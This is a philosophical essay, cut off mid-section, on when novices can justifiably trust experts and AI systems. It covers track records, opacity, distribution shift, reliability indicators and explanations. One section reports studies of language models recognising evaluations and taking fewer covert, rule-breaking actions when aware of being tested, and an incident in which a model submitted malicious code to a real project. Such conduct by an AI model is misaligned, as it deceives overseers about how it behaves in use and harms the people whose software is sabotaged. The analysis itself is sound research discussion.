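# Grounds for trusting experts beyond track record, and whether AI systems can meet them

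## Experts, novices and reasons for trust

Trusting an expert, such as a doctor, engineer or lawyer, means believing what they say about a matter one cannot judge for oneself. Philosophers have long asked what makes this reasonable. A patient whose physician proposes a course of chemotherapy, with particular drugs, doses and dates, must accept or refuse the plan. She can ask how the physician arrived at it, but the answer may not help her. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a 2022 Cambridge doctoral thesis, argues that if an explanation is detailed enough to support the plan strongly, a patient is unlikely to recognise that it does, because she lacks the necessary training.

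If the plan comes from a diagnostic model, a program that has learned from the records of earlier patients, the physician may be unable to say how the model reached it. In one respect the patient is no worse off, since she could not follow the reasoning before either. But her other reasons for following the advice may have changed. Past success is one such reason, and a model can have a long record of it. A physician can also explain her reasoning, admit doubt and change her mind. Colleagues can check her work, and a medical board can take away her licence. It is much less clear how far the patient has comparable reasons to trust the model.

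### Who counts as an expert

Many later writers start from the definition of an expert that Goldman (2001) gave in *Experts*. An expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Goldman also required a substantial body of true beliefs, because where nearly everyone is badly wrong, a person who avoids a few common errors is still no expert. He admitted that this threshold is vague. An expert must also be able to use this knowledge to reach true answers to new questions. Expertise in this sense does not depend on anyone recognising it, whereas a "reputational expert" is someone whom many people believe to be an expert. Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, cites unrecognised geniuses and charlatans to show that a person can have either status without the other.

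Goldman's novice has no opinions in the domain, or too little confidence in her opinions to use them to judge the experts. She also remains a novice at least until she has to decide, because she lacks the time, money or ability to learn more. Her problem therefore differs from that of an oncologist, who can compare a colleague's opinion with her own knowledge.

Grundmann raises several difficulties for definitions of expertise that count true beliefs. A gullible person who believes whatever she hears may pick up more truths than her careful neighbours. A sceptic who believes almost nothing will have very few false beliefs. Requiring many beliefs and a reliable way of forming them deals with both cases, but a harder one remains. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his close friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who answers any question Max puts to him. Max can give true answers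 on demand, yet he is plainly not a mathematician. Goldman's definition does not clearly exclude him, because it allows an expert to draw on outside data-banks. Grundmann thinks the case defeats such definitions and instead defines expertise by the evidence a person has and her skill in reasoning from it. For a novice who only wants the right answer, though, Max would serve nearly as well as Andrew for as long as Andrew keeps answering, so Goldman's definition is good enough for deciding whom to believe.

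The definition fits machines less clearly, since they may have no beliefs. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) contrasts accounts that require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons with functional accounts, which require only that it be in a better position to supply knowledge. He favours the functional kind, partly because some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. That argument needs more support, since people also consult thermometers without considering them authorities on fever. But whether the patient is relying on an authority or an instrument, she needs to know whether its output is likely to be right.

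### Justified dependence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was of a certain type. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He concluded that if person A has good reasons to believe a proposition *p*, and person B has good reasons to believe that A has such reasons, then B also has good reasons to believe *p*. In his view, this holds even if B has not made A's inquiry, could never become competent to make it, and cannot understand A's evidence. He argued that anyone who denies this must accept that most beliefs in any complex culture are irrational and, oddly, that people become less rational as their culture learns more.

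First-order reasons for a claim are the evidence and reasoning that directly support it. For a physician's chemotherapy plan, they include the biopsy, the trial results and the pharmacology of the drugs. Higher-order reasons are reasons to think that a source has good first-order reasons. The patient has mostly higher-order reasons, such as the physician's training or a second opinion from another hospital.

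Hardwig went further and denied that higher-order reasons are evidence for *p*. He reasoned that the case for the treatment gets no stronger when the patient learns that her physician has evidence for it. This is hard to accept, because testimony ordinarily counts as evidence, and Hardwig's own best example undermines his claim. He described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained. Some fifty physicists had spent about fifty person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places then divided up the analysis. If a colleague's report is not evidence, hardly any of the 99 had evidence for their own result, and a layperson who believed them would be relying on people in much the same position as herself. Hardwig anticipated some resistance and replied that most of his argument needs only the weaker point that B's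 reasons depend on A's. That point seems right, since a chain of authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig was not hopeful that a layperson could find good reasons to trust an expert. She can ask one doctor about another, but then she depends on the second doctor too, and her own questioning will catch only the more obvious quacks. He concluded that, in general, she should defer unless she has grounds to think the expert biased or dishonest. Goldman objected that Hardwig, who in later work called such trust "blind", had paid too little attention to the reasons a novice can acquire while remaining a novice. In one of Goldman's examples, a man sits in a parked car with his eyes closed and hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. He has some reason to believe the descriptions. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker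 is wearing a blindfold. This discovery concerns only the speaker, but it is enough to destroy his reason for believing the descriptions.

Philosophers also disagree about how completely a novice should defer. Preemptionists hold that the authority's verdict replaces the novice's own reasons, because someone who mixes her own opinion with that of a more reliable source will tend to be right less often. Lange argues against applying this view to AI. He thinks a user should add an AI system's output to her other reasons. She should by default defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but hold back in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or she knows something that the system probably did not take into account. The last situation includes, for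 example, a patient with an allergy missing from her medical records. To recognize the other three, she needs knowledge about the system but no medical knowledge, so it matters a great deal whether she has access to higher-order reasons.

### Trust, trustworthiness and justification

Discussions of trust in AI often confuse whether a source is trustworthy, whether someone trusts it, and whether that trust is justified. Here, a source is trustworthy if it is competent and honest enough for people to rely on what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry treats trustworthiness as a property of the trusted party and trust as an attitude of the person who trusts. On many accounts, this attitude differs from mere reliance because others can betray it. The entry also notes that trust can be justified even when the trusted party is not trustworthy. Whether trust is justified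 is therefore a separate question, about the trusting person's reasons.

Whether an expert is trustworthy and whether someone is justified in trusting that expert are separate questions. If a patient checks her surgeon's record with the hospital and the licensing board but is deceived by a very good forgery, she is justified in trusting him even though he is untrustworthy. Another patient who picks an excellent surgeon because he has a deep voice has no good reason for her trust, even though he deserves it.

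*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports a March poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32 percent of American adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In a Pew Research Center survey released in October, about 78 percent were open to AI translating information for patients, while 47 percent thought it would damage relations between patients and doctors. Such surveys measure what people trust, or say they would trust, but not whether they trust too much or too little. Automation researchers call the first error overtrust, meaning confidence in a system that does not warrant it, and the second undertrust, meaning rejection of a system that is safe and reliable (*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, 2026). Someone who avoids both errors may still have done so by luck, like the patient who liked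 the surgeon's voice.

### How a model can be visible and opaque

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which do a great deal of simple arithmetic. Their ancestor, the perceptron of 1958, takes a few inputs that are each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. It returns 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Anyone can work out the rule it follows from the weights and the threshold. For example, if the inputs are fever and cough, both weights are 1, and the threshold is 1.5, it returns 1 only for a patient who has both symptoms. If the threshold is 0.5, it returns 1 for a patient who has at least one.

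A modern network has many layers of such units, each taking the previous layer's results as its inputs. Nobody chooses the weights. Engineers start from random values and feed in an example whose answer they already have, such as a scan that a pathologist has labelled. A training program measures how far the network's output is from that answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with a very large number of examples. The trained network consists of the resulting weights and instructions for combining them.

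Anyone who has the file can print out every weight and trace a new scan through the layers to the final label. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, explains why this does not make the network understandable. The trace does not show why the network got this image right, or how much each unit contributed. The reasons are not there in a form that a person could read, however skilled. Creel divides what people may know about a computer system into three kinds of transparency:

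- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models can lose it as programmers add local fixes that have no theoretical motive.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists found errors in two standard software packages only when they ran the same model in both and compared the results.
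- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with a particular machine and particular data. If a program predicts reoffending from arrest records, and police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, neither the algorithm nor the code will reveal the bias.

Having one kind of transparency does not guarantee having another. The engineers who build a deep network know its learning algorithm and can read all of their code, but they still lack functional transparency for the procedure the network has learned.

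Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers use "opacity" sometimes for a property of AI systems and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with them. The distinction matters to the patient because her physician's reasoning is opaque to her but largely open to another oncologist, while the workings of a deep network are usually opaque to the patient, the oncologist and the engineers. Hardwig's layperson relies on someone who has the evidence and can explain how it bears on the case. A diagnostic network has been trained on a great deal of evidence, but perhaps nobody can explain how that evidence bears on this patient. This weakens the grounds for trusting the network but does not clearly remove them, since human experts can be opaque even to their peers. The mathematician Ramanujan reached correct solutions to many hard problems without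 having proofs, and Grundmann counts him as an expert to whom lay mathematicians should have deferred.

A classifier returns only a label or a score, such as "malignant, 0.93". Creel reports that doctors have avoided some diagnostic tools that reduce error because they distrust tools that give no reasons. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has learned to continue text, so it can write out reasons along with its answer. Many current models also write a chain of thought, a stretch of text produced on the way to the answer. This text may not report what actually produced the answer, but it does affect readers. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a displayed chain of thought leads people to see the model as humanlike and intellectually superior, and to defer to it. It contrasts chatbots with a washing machine that predicts its own running time,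 whose owner can learn how far to rely on the prediction by timing the cycle. The argument concerns what causes trust, and people might defer just as much to a model whose displayed reasoning read well but made no sense.

### Two lists of grounds

Goldman listed five sources of evidence for a novice who faces two rival experts: the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's; the agreement of further experts with one side or the other; appraisals by people in a position to judge the experts, including degrees and professional accreditation; evidence of the experts' interests and biases; and their track records. He did not claim that the list was complete.

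A more recent list has AI systems in view. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, all of them at Google DeepMind or Google Research, ask when people should trust AI agents that gather, assess and produce knowledge with little supervision. They require three properties:

- *Demonstrable competence* takes in Goldman's track record and asks for more: agreed thresholds for each domain, tests under expert supervision, and accuracy that holds up as the facts change.
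- *Falsifiability* means that an agent lays out its evidence and reasoning so that others can prove it wrong, and states the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
- *Epistemically virtuous behaviour* covers truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and readiness to revise beliefs. What counts is reliable conduct, whatever the agent's inner states.

The newer list shares track record with Goldman's and partly shares argument. Goldman was interested in what a novice can gather from a debate, while Marchal and colleagues want reasoning that auditors can test. Their list adds openness to refutation, awareness of one's limits and willingness to update. As they note, Hardwig's later work had already made well-placed trust depend partly on experts recognising where their expertise ends. Goldman also lists agreement among experts and the interests of the source,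 neither of which is among the three properties. The omission of interests is notable because the framework comes from a company that sells AI models. Both works include outside appraisal, but Marchal and colleagues place it in the institutions around an agent, such as systems of credentials and public procedures for correcting errors.

The lists also differ in kind, since Goldman's items are evidence that a novice might obtain, while competence, falsifiability and virtue are properties of an agent. These properties can make a source trustworthy without making anyone's trust in it justified. For example, a diagnostic model may consistently flag the cases it is likely to get wrong, but a patient who cannot find this out has no more reason to believe the model.

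## What a track record shows and where it stops

Of the reasons to trust an expert, past success seems the easiest for a novice to check herself. Goldman thought it might be her best evidence when two experts disagree. But it is puzzling that she can use it at all, because she would have to know which of an expert's past answers were right, and a novice cannot judge that.

### How a novice can keep score

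Goldman replied that a claim is out of a novice's reach only relative to a particular time and place. His example is the prediction that an eclipse of the sun will occur on 22 April 2130 in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In 2000, people without training in astronomy could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in the streets of Santa Fe will know. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, her neighbours can infer that she has information and a method they lack, without learning any astronomy themselves.

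A driver may not know which part of her car has failed, but she can tell whether the car starts after a mechanic replaces one. If there were hundreds of parts to choose from, the mechanic probably didn't succeed by luck. Goldman makes this point about doctors, who choose among tens of thousands of medicines, and about the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon. A run of correct answers to yes-or-no questions is weaker evidence of skill, because each answer is easier to guess.

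Few track records are as easy to check as the astronomer's. A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it. Testing whether the drug works takes a controlled trial, which other people run and report. A diagnostic model's score likewise depends on biopsies or pathologists' labels, and usually reaches the patient as a figure published by the developer or the hospital. In both cases, she relies on testimony about the record. Sometimes even that testimony is unavailable. Goldman notes that a juror has no opportunity to look up the past performance of expert witnesses.

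In some domains, outsiders never find out which answers are right. Nguyen (2020), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a domain a cognitive island if people need expertise in it to recognise its experts. Non-experts have no test for expertise that they can apply, either in the domain itself or in another domain connected to it. Ethics and the appreciation of art are plausible examples. Nguyen warns that people with poor judgement can choose bad advisers in these domains, whose advice then reinforces their mistakes, though he does not think that novices are helpless. Chatbots answer questions about ethics as fluently as questions about arithmetic, but a high score in arithmetic is little evidence that their ethical advice is good.

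### Luck and selection

Suppose a diagnostic model has made no errors in 300 cases. If its true error rate were 1 percent and its errors were independent, it would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of making none. The 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is therefore about 1 percent. After *n* cases without error, the bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so it takes about 3,000 such cases to lower it to one in a thousand. The bound applies only to the mixture of cases in the sample. If 30 of the 300 patients had a certain rare disease, the bound for that disease is about 9.5 percent.

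Selection can also make a record look good. If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average about one of them will get all ten right, and a novice who hears only from that person will be impressed. A company that tests its model on many benchmarks and publishes only the best scores gives its customers the same kind of evidence. Selection can work against an expert too. Huang, in *Track Records*, mentions the leading scientist who takes on only the hardest problems and so has a worse record than her abilities deserve.

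Huang then asks what would happen if everyone could see complete and correctly scored records. In her computer simulation, a community of scientists tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her beliefs, some more carefully than others. The simulation scores each scientist's prediction of the next toss, and everyone can see all the scores. In one version, the scientists rely only on their own tosses. In the other, most of them also move towards the average opinion of the scientists with the best records, a group that ranges from the top 5 percent to the top half, depending on how choosy the scientist is.

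Listening to the best performers made the community less accurate on average. It also weakened the connection between a scientist's standing among her peers and the accuracy of her beliefs. Early in the simulation, some scientists had good records by luck, and others adopted their opinions. Once most of them held similar views, their predictions were too similar for the records to show who was more accurate. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, and improved less when half of them chose their informants at random.

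The simulation is very simple, and Huang acknowledges that a similar model by Bruner and Holman, in which scientists learn more slowly whom to consult, gave a more hopeful result. Still, the simulation gives a reason to discount early success. This is hard to do with AI systems, because developers often replace a model before it has been in use for long.

### Whether the record covers the next case

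Small samples are less of a problem for models than for physicians. A model can answer thousands of test questions in a day, enough to make the sampling error small. But more questions of the same kind will not help if they differ from the cases in which people will use the model.

A model might be right about 95 percent of common cases and 50 percent of rare ones. If a tenth of the test cases are rare, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50, or 90.5 percent. In a referral hospital where four tenths of the cases are rare, the same model will be right only 77 percent of the time. This is a simple form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is used on. For a patient who knows that her condition is rare, the relevant figure is the model's 50 percent accuracy on rare cases.

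Other shifts are harder to quantify. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Durán considers it a success in the United States, though he mentions reports that some of IBM's claims were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best judgement. He concludes that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. The local doctors, rather than Watson, could have been wrong. But if American doctors supplied the standard of correctness, Watson's record in the United States partly measured how well it matched American practice.

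Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that such problems affect deep learning in general. He calls evidence that consists only of past success "brute inductive", and denies that it can by itself justify scientists in relying on a deep network. The overall record of deep learning does not help, because nobody knows how many failed networks researchers have thrown away. The record of a particular network normally comes from a test set, a random selection of examples that its developers held back from training. A high score is good evidence that the network will do well on further examples from the same source, but according to Duede, scientists do not yet understand when it will also do well on examples from elsewhere.

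Part of the difficulty is underspecification, meaning that the training and test data do not determine which of many possible networks the developers get. Since training starts from random weights, repeated runs on the same data can produce different networks with equally good scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) found that networks with equal test scores can perform differently in use. For instance, one network might detect malignant moles by their ragged borders, while another relies on the rulers that dermatologists place beside suspicious moles in photographs. Both will do well on photographs from the same clinic, but only the network that relies on borders will work in a clinic that uses no rulers. Opacity makes this worse because the developers cannot easily tell from the weights which kind of network they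 have.

Duede also points out that many real-world quantities have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. A test set may therefore contain many unusual cases and still omit most of the kinds that exist. This objection to test scores is weaker than it seems, because if each answer is simply right or wrong, the calculation for 300 cases without an error holds for any distribution, provided the cases are a random sample of those the model will be given. Fat tails matter more when a single error could be disastrous, or when someone has only an average score by which to judge the answer to one strange case.

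Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks, but only if the justification includes something besides the score. He also thinks this justification differs from the one for trusting instruments or human experts. Human experts face distribution shift too. A doctor who moves from Norway to Nigeria will meet diseases she has rarely or never treated, but she at least knows that she has moved.

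### When a model recognises a test

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were which. The score was the probability of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

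*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, when they are aware of being evaluated than when they are not. A test of covert behaviour can therefore make a model look safer than it will be in use.

Such results are hard to interpret. In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the institute later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The drop in attacks alone doesn't show whether the newer models were better behaved or only better at noticing tests.

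Predicting a system's behaviour in use from its test results assumes that it works the same way in both settings. Volkswagen, for example, fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced the exhaust fumes only then. Repeating the same kind of test would never have exposed the difference. For AI systems, this worry applies more to conduct than to knowledge. A model that recognises a medical exam still needs medical knowledge to pass, but recognising the exam could make it more careful or more honest than it is with patients.

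### The case for relying on results

Medicine provides a strong argument against asking for much more than good results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and the reason it helps is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible explanations, however, have done a good deal of harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, and it took clinical trials to show that they were mistaken. In a large trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which researchers hoped would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, more of those who took the supplements developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. When doctors understand causes this poorly, a careful test of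 whether a treatment works is better evidence than a theory of why it should.

Likewise, if an opaque diagnostic model finds more cancers than one simple enough for a doctor to follow, a hospital that insists on the simple model will miss cancers it could have found. Some authors have called this insistence a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. That gives designers a practical reason to build interpretable systems, since a model can't help patients if doctors refuse to use it. But the clinicians' preference for them may still be unreasonable.

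The argument for accuracy supports using a model only for the task on which someone has measured its accuracy, which brings it closer to Duede's view. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. The low figure was correct as a prediction of deaths under the usual care, but using it to decide who could safely go home would have been deadly, and the model had no record of success at that task. Even those who put accuracy first should therefore want developers to name the tested use, try the model on data from several places and compare it with standard care in trials, and want hospitals to keep measuring its accuracy once it is in use.

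### What reliability indicators add

Computational reliabilism is an attempt to say what can justify belief in a computer's output when nobody can survey the steps that produced it. It adapts a theory of Goldman's on which a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, first worked it out for computer simulations. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results, on this view, if it produces true results most of the time. The comparison is with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup tomorrow more likely, whereas a good cup from a poor machine was just luck. Durán and Formanek give four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

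- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model on which it is based. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- *Robustness analysis* looks for results that recur in models with different structures, and then for the shared structure that produces them.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations* records which techniques have worked in earlier programs.
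- *Expert knowledge* includes specialists' judgements about the assumptions in a model and about the range in which its results should fall.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extends the theory to medicine, using an imagined system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Because dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right even though they cannot follow the system's workings, but this does not yet justify them in giving it. Similarly, a reliable prediction that a premature baby will develop sepsis does not by itself settle when to start antibiotics. Some doctors will start them at once, while others will wait for symptoms because of the side effects.

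Writers disagree about whether all this amounts to more than a track record. Durán says reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" and defines it as a propensity, or tendency, to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the theory as frequentist, which would tie reliability to how often a system is actually right. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, consider the theory compatible with both readings. Even if reliability is a propensity, people still need evidence of it, and much of the available evidence is past performance.

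Validation is a form of track record, since it consists of comparing outputs with known answers. A history of implementations is also a track record, though of techniques. For example, Durán counts the known success of BenevolentAI's search method in favour of the system, which helped researchers identify an arthritis drug as a treatment for Covid-19. Verification is different, because a programmer can show that a simulation solves its equations correctly before anyone compares the results with the world. But it gives little reason to trust a deep network, because engineers can verify the training program but have no specification against which to check the procedure that the network learned.

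Robustness analysis has a similar weakness. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into regions connected by travel. They agreed closely about when the epidemic would peak, which suggests that the timing did not depend on assumptions specific to either simulation. Researchers can also check whether several deep networks agree, but finding the shared structure responsible for the agreement requires the sort of understanding that the networks' opacity prevents.

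Expert knowledge adds the most to the score, although Durán and Formanek call it a rather weak source by itself. Durán illustrates this with a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On about 1,850 identity photographs it scored 0.954 on the scale that Needham and colleagues used, which Durán treats as roughly 95 percent accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for using a person's face to conclude that he was a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network took no account of either. Knowing this, which the score could not have shown, gives someone good reason to doubt that the pattern will hold in other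 photographs.

Ferrario and colleagues add indicators more directly related to use, including validation on outside data, separate results for relevant subgroups, stress tests for foreseeable shifts, and monitoring after deployment. Most of these are again records of performance, but they come from conditions closer to those in which people will rely on the system. Computational reliabilism therefore goes beyond a test score by calling for more varied records and for knowledge of the subject that bears on whether success will continue.

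The theory helps the patient less than it helps researchers. Its simplest version counts a person as justified in believing a reliable model even if she trusts it only because she likes its logo. Durán and Formanek partly avoid this result by requiring researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to establish reliability, but they admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. A patient who follows it soon has to trust others, such as the hospital that bought the model or the regulator that approved it.

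### A public record in forecasting

AI systems can build a record like that of Goldman's astronomer by forecasting. Metaculus publishes questions about future events, collects probabilities from people and AI systems, and scores them once the answers are known. In *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the news agency AFP (2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI system had previously won the contest, which is open to both people and AI systems.

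The winner of a single contest may have won partly by luck. A separate comparison in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) is more informative because it compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it was 20 points.

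These scores can show a reader who knows nothing about international politics or economics that the best bots now forecast about as well as professionals on questions of this kind. Few patients have evidence this good about their doctors. Test recognition is also less of a worry here, because recognizing a contest doesn't give a bot the answers. But contest questions need clear answers within a fairly short time, so the scores provide little evidence of how well bots forecast events in 2050 or judge whether a policy is wise. The scores also apply only to the systems tested, and an updated bot may perform differently.

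Suppose one of these bots gives a 5 percent chance that a certain bank will fail next month. Its average score over hundreds of earlier questions is a good reason to take the figure seriously, but few of those questions may have been about banks, or the bot may have missed a change in the law. An explanation might reveal the omission, and an independent forecaster might catch it. The bot might also indicate that the case is unusual, if it can recognise this. Such further grounds are valuable because they can help someone judge whether the record covers the next case.

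## What a novice can learn from an explanation

An explanation can show a novice that an expert has overlooked something. A patient who hears why her physician chose a drug may realise that nobody has considered her allergy. But she cannot judge most of the explanation. Hearing it justifies trusting the physician more only if she has some reason to think that a worse physician would have explained the choice less well.

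### Direct and indirect justification

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. Sometimes she doesn't understand the words, as when a physician tells her that her tumour overexpresses HER2. At other times she understands the statement but has no way to assess it, as when the physician says that a drug halves the risk of relapse. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and she may be able to check them. For example, a patient who remembers taking penicillin can check the statement "You have never reacted badly to penicillin" from memory.

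An argument gives a hearer direct justification if she has good reason to accept its premises and to think that they support its conclusion. Novices seldom get this from experts, because many of the premises are esoteric. Even a patient who accepted every premise of her doctor's argument for a treatment would struggle to judge how strongly they support it, and she would not know most of the facts that could count against it.

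Indirect justification comes from the way an expert argues. Suppose two oncologists, Adams and Brown, disagree in front of a patient. Adams has an apparent rebuttal whenever Brown offers evidence, but Brown never answers Adams's evidence. The patient cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct. Goldman thinks the patient can still infer that Adams probably knows more, since this would explain how the debate went, and that Adams's conclusion is therefore more likely to be true.

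This inference is only as good as the explanation behind it. Adams might instead have more practice at debating, or fewer scruples about making up rebuttals. Goldman also counts quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, but a much weaker one, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that a confident manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in adversarial courts.

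### Explanation as evidence of understanding

Even in an ordinary consultation, where no other expert is arguing against her, a physician's explanation may be evidence that she understands the case, and understanding is a reason to expect her to do well on cases unlike those in her record. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates the connection with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and gets 83 percent of the test questions right. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. It gets only 76 percent right because it ignores air resistance. But LOOK-UP has no entry for a time that nobody measured, while EQUATION will give a good answer as long as air resistance is small, so someone who relied on the scores alone would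 choose the wrong system for new cases.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two main accounts of understanding. On model-based accounts, understanding is something inside the system, such as a representation of how distance depends on time, while on ability-based accounts it is what the system can do, such as say what would have happened if things had been different. The evidence from real networks is mixed. Researchers found that a language model trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello had recovered the rules and the state of the board. Another system, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets, so it might fail when a driver had to take a detour.

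An explanation is indirect evidence of understanding on either account. Students can recite an explanation they don't understand, so a good examiner asks a question the textbook doesn't answer. Language models have learned from an enormous number of human explanations, so a fluent explanation from a model is weaker evidence than the same words from a student. Follow-up questions help with models too, but someone has to judge the replies, and a novice often can't. She also can't assume that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer.

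In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that AI systems cannot be experts, however accurate they are. They draw on virtue epistemology, a family of theories that explain knowledge and expertise through the intellectual abilities of the person who has them. On the accounts they adopt, an expert must understand her subject and exercise certain intellectual abilities, and they hold that AI systems do neither. They therefore deny that people ought to rely on a system just because its predictions are accurate. In their view, a person who masters a system, as a radiologist might master a diagnostic model, can form a hybrid agent with it that is both an expert and an authority. They think debates about trust in AI should concern this hybrid agent rather than the system alone.

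Defenders of a functional view can accept that AI systems are not experts in this sense and deny that it matters, because on their view an authority needs only to be in a better position to supply knowledge. Lange adopts a more demanding definition from the philosopher Jäger. The authority must also be able and willing to help, and the person consulting it must recognise this, but the definition does not explicitly require understanding. Majszak and Sartori (2026) say in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the popular comparison between AI and human experts was never meant to show that AI is an expert, only that it can be a source of authority and trust. Part of the disagreement is about what the concept of an expert is for. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce contrasts accounts in which experts give laypeople information they lack with accounts in which experts advance their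 discipline. He favours the second kind, but a patient mainly needs information.

It is also hard to defend the claim that all AI systems lack understanding. If understanding is an ability, a system that keeps answering new what-if questions correctly has it. The Othello network seems to have some understanding, and the taxi network much less, if understanding is an internal model. The functional reply still requires someone to show that the system is in a better position than its user on the case at hand. Evidence of understanding would have helped to show this, and without it people have to rely mostly on past performance.

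### When winning an argument is evidence

How strongly a win in debate suggests that a source is right depends on how often the source would have won if it had been wrong. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of a win when the source is right by the probability of a win when it is wrong. Multiplying the old odds that the source is right by this ratio gives the new odds.

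Suppose a source wins 90 percent of its debates when it is right and 30 percent when it is wrong. The ratio of these rates is 3, so a novice who gave the source a 50 percent chance of being right should raise that to 75 percent after seeing it win. A more skilful source might win 95 percent of the time when right and 90 percent when wrong. Its ratio is about 1.06, so a win should move her only from 50 to 51 percent. She would learn more from seeing this source lose. It loses 5 percent of the time when right and 10 percent when wrong, so a loss halves the odds that it is right.

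Goldman's inference from the debate between Adams and Brown therefore works only if it is much harder to argue well for a false conclusion than for a true one. This is often plausible for human specialists, since a rival who knows the field can expose an invented rebuttal. It is less plausible when one side can produce arguments much faster than anyone can answer them.

### AI as a persuader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, exchanged messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

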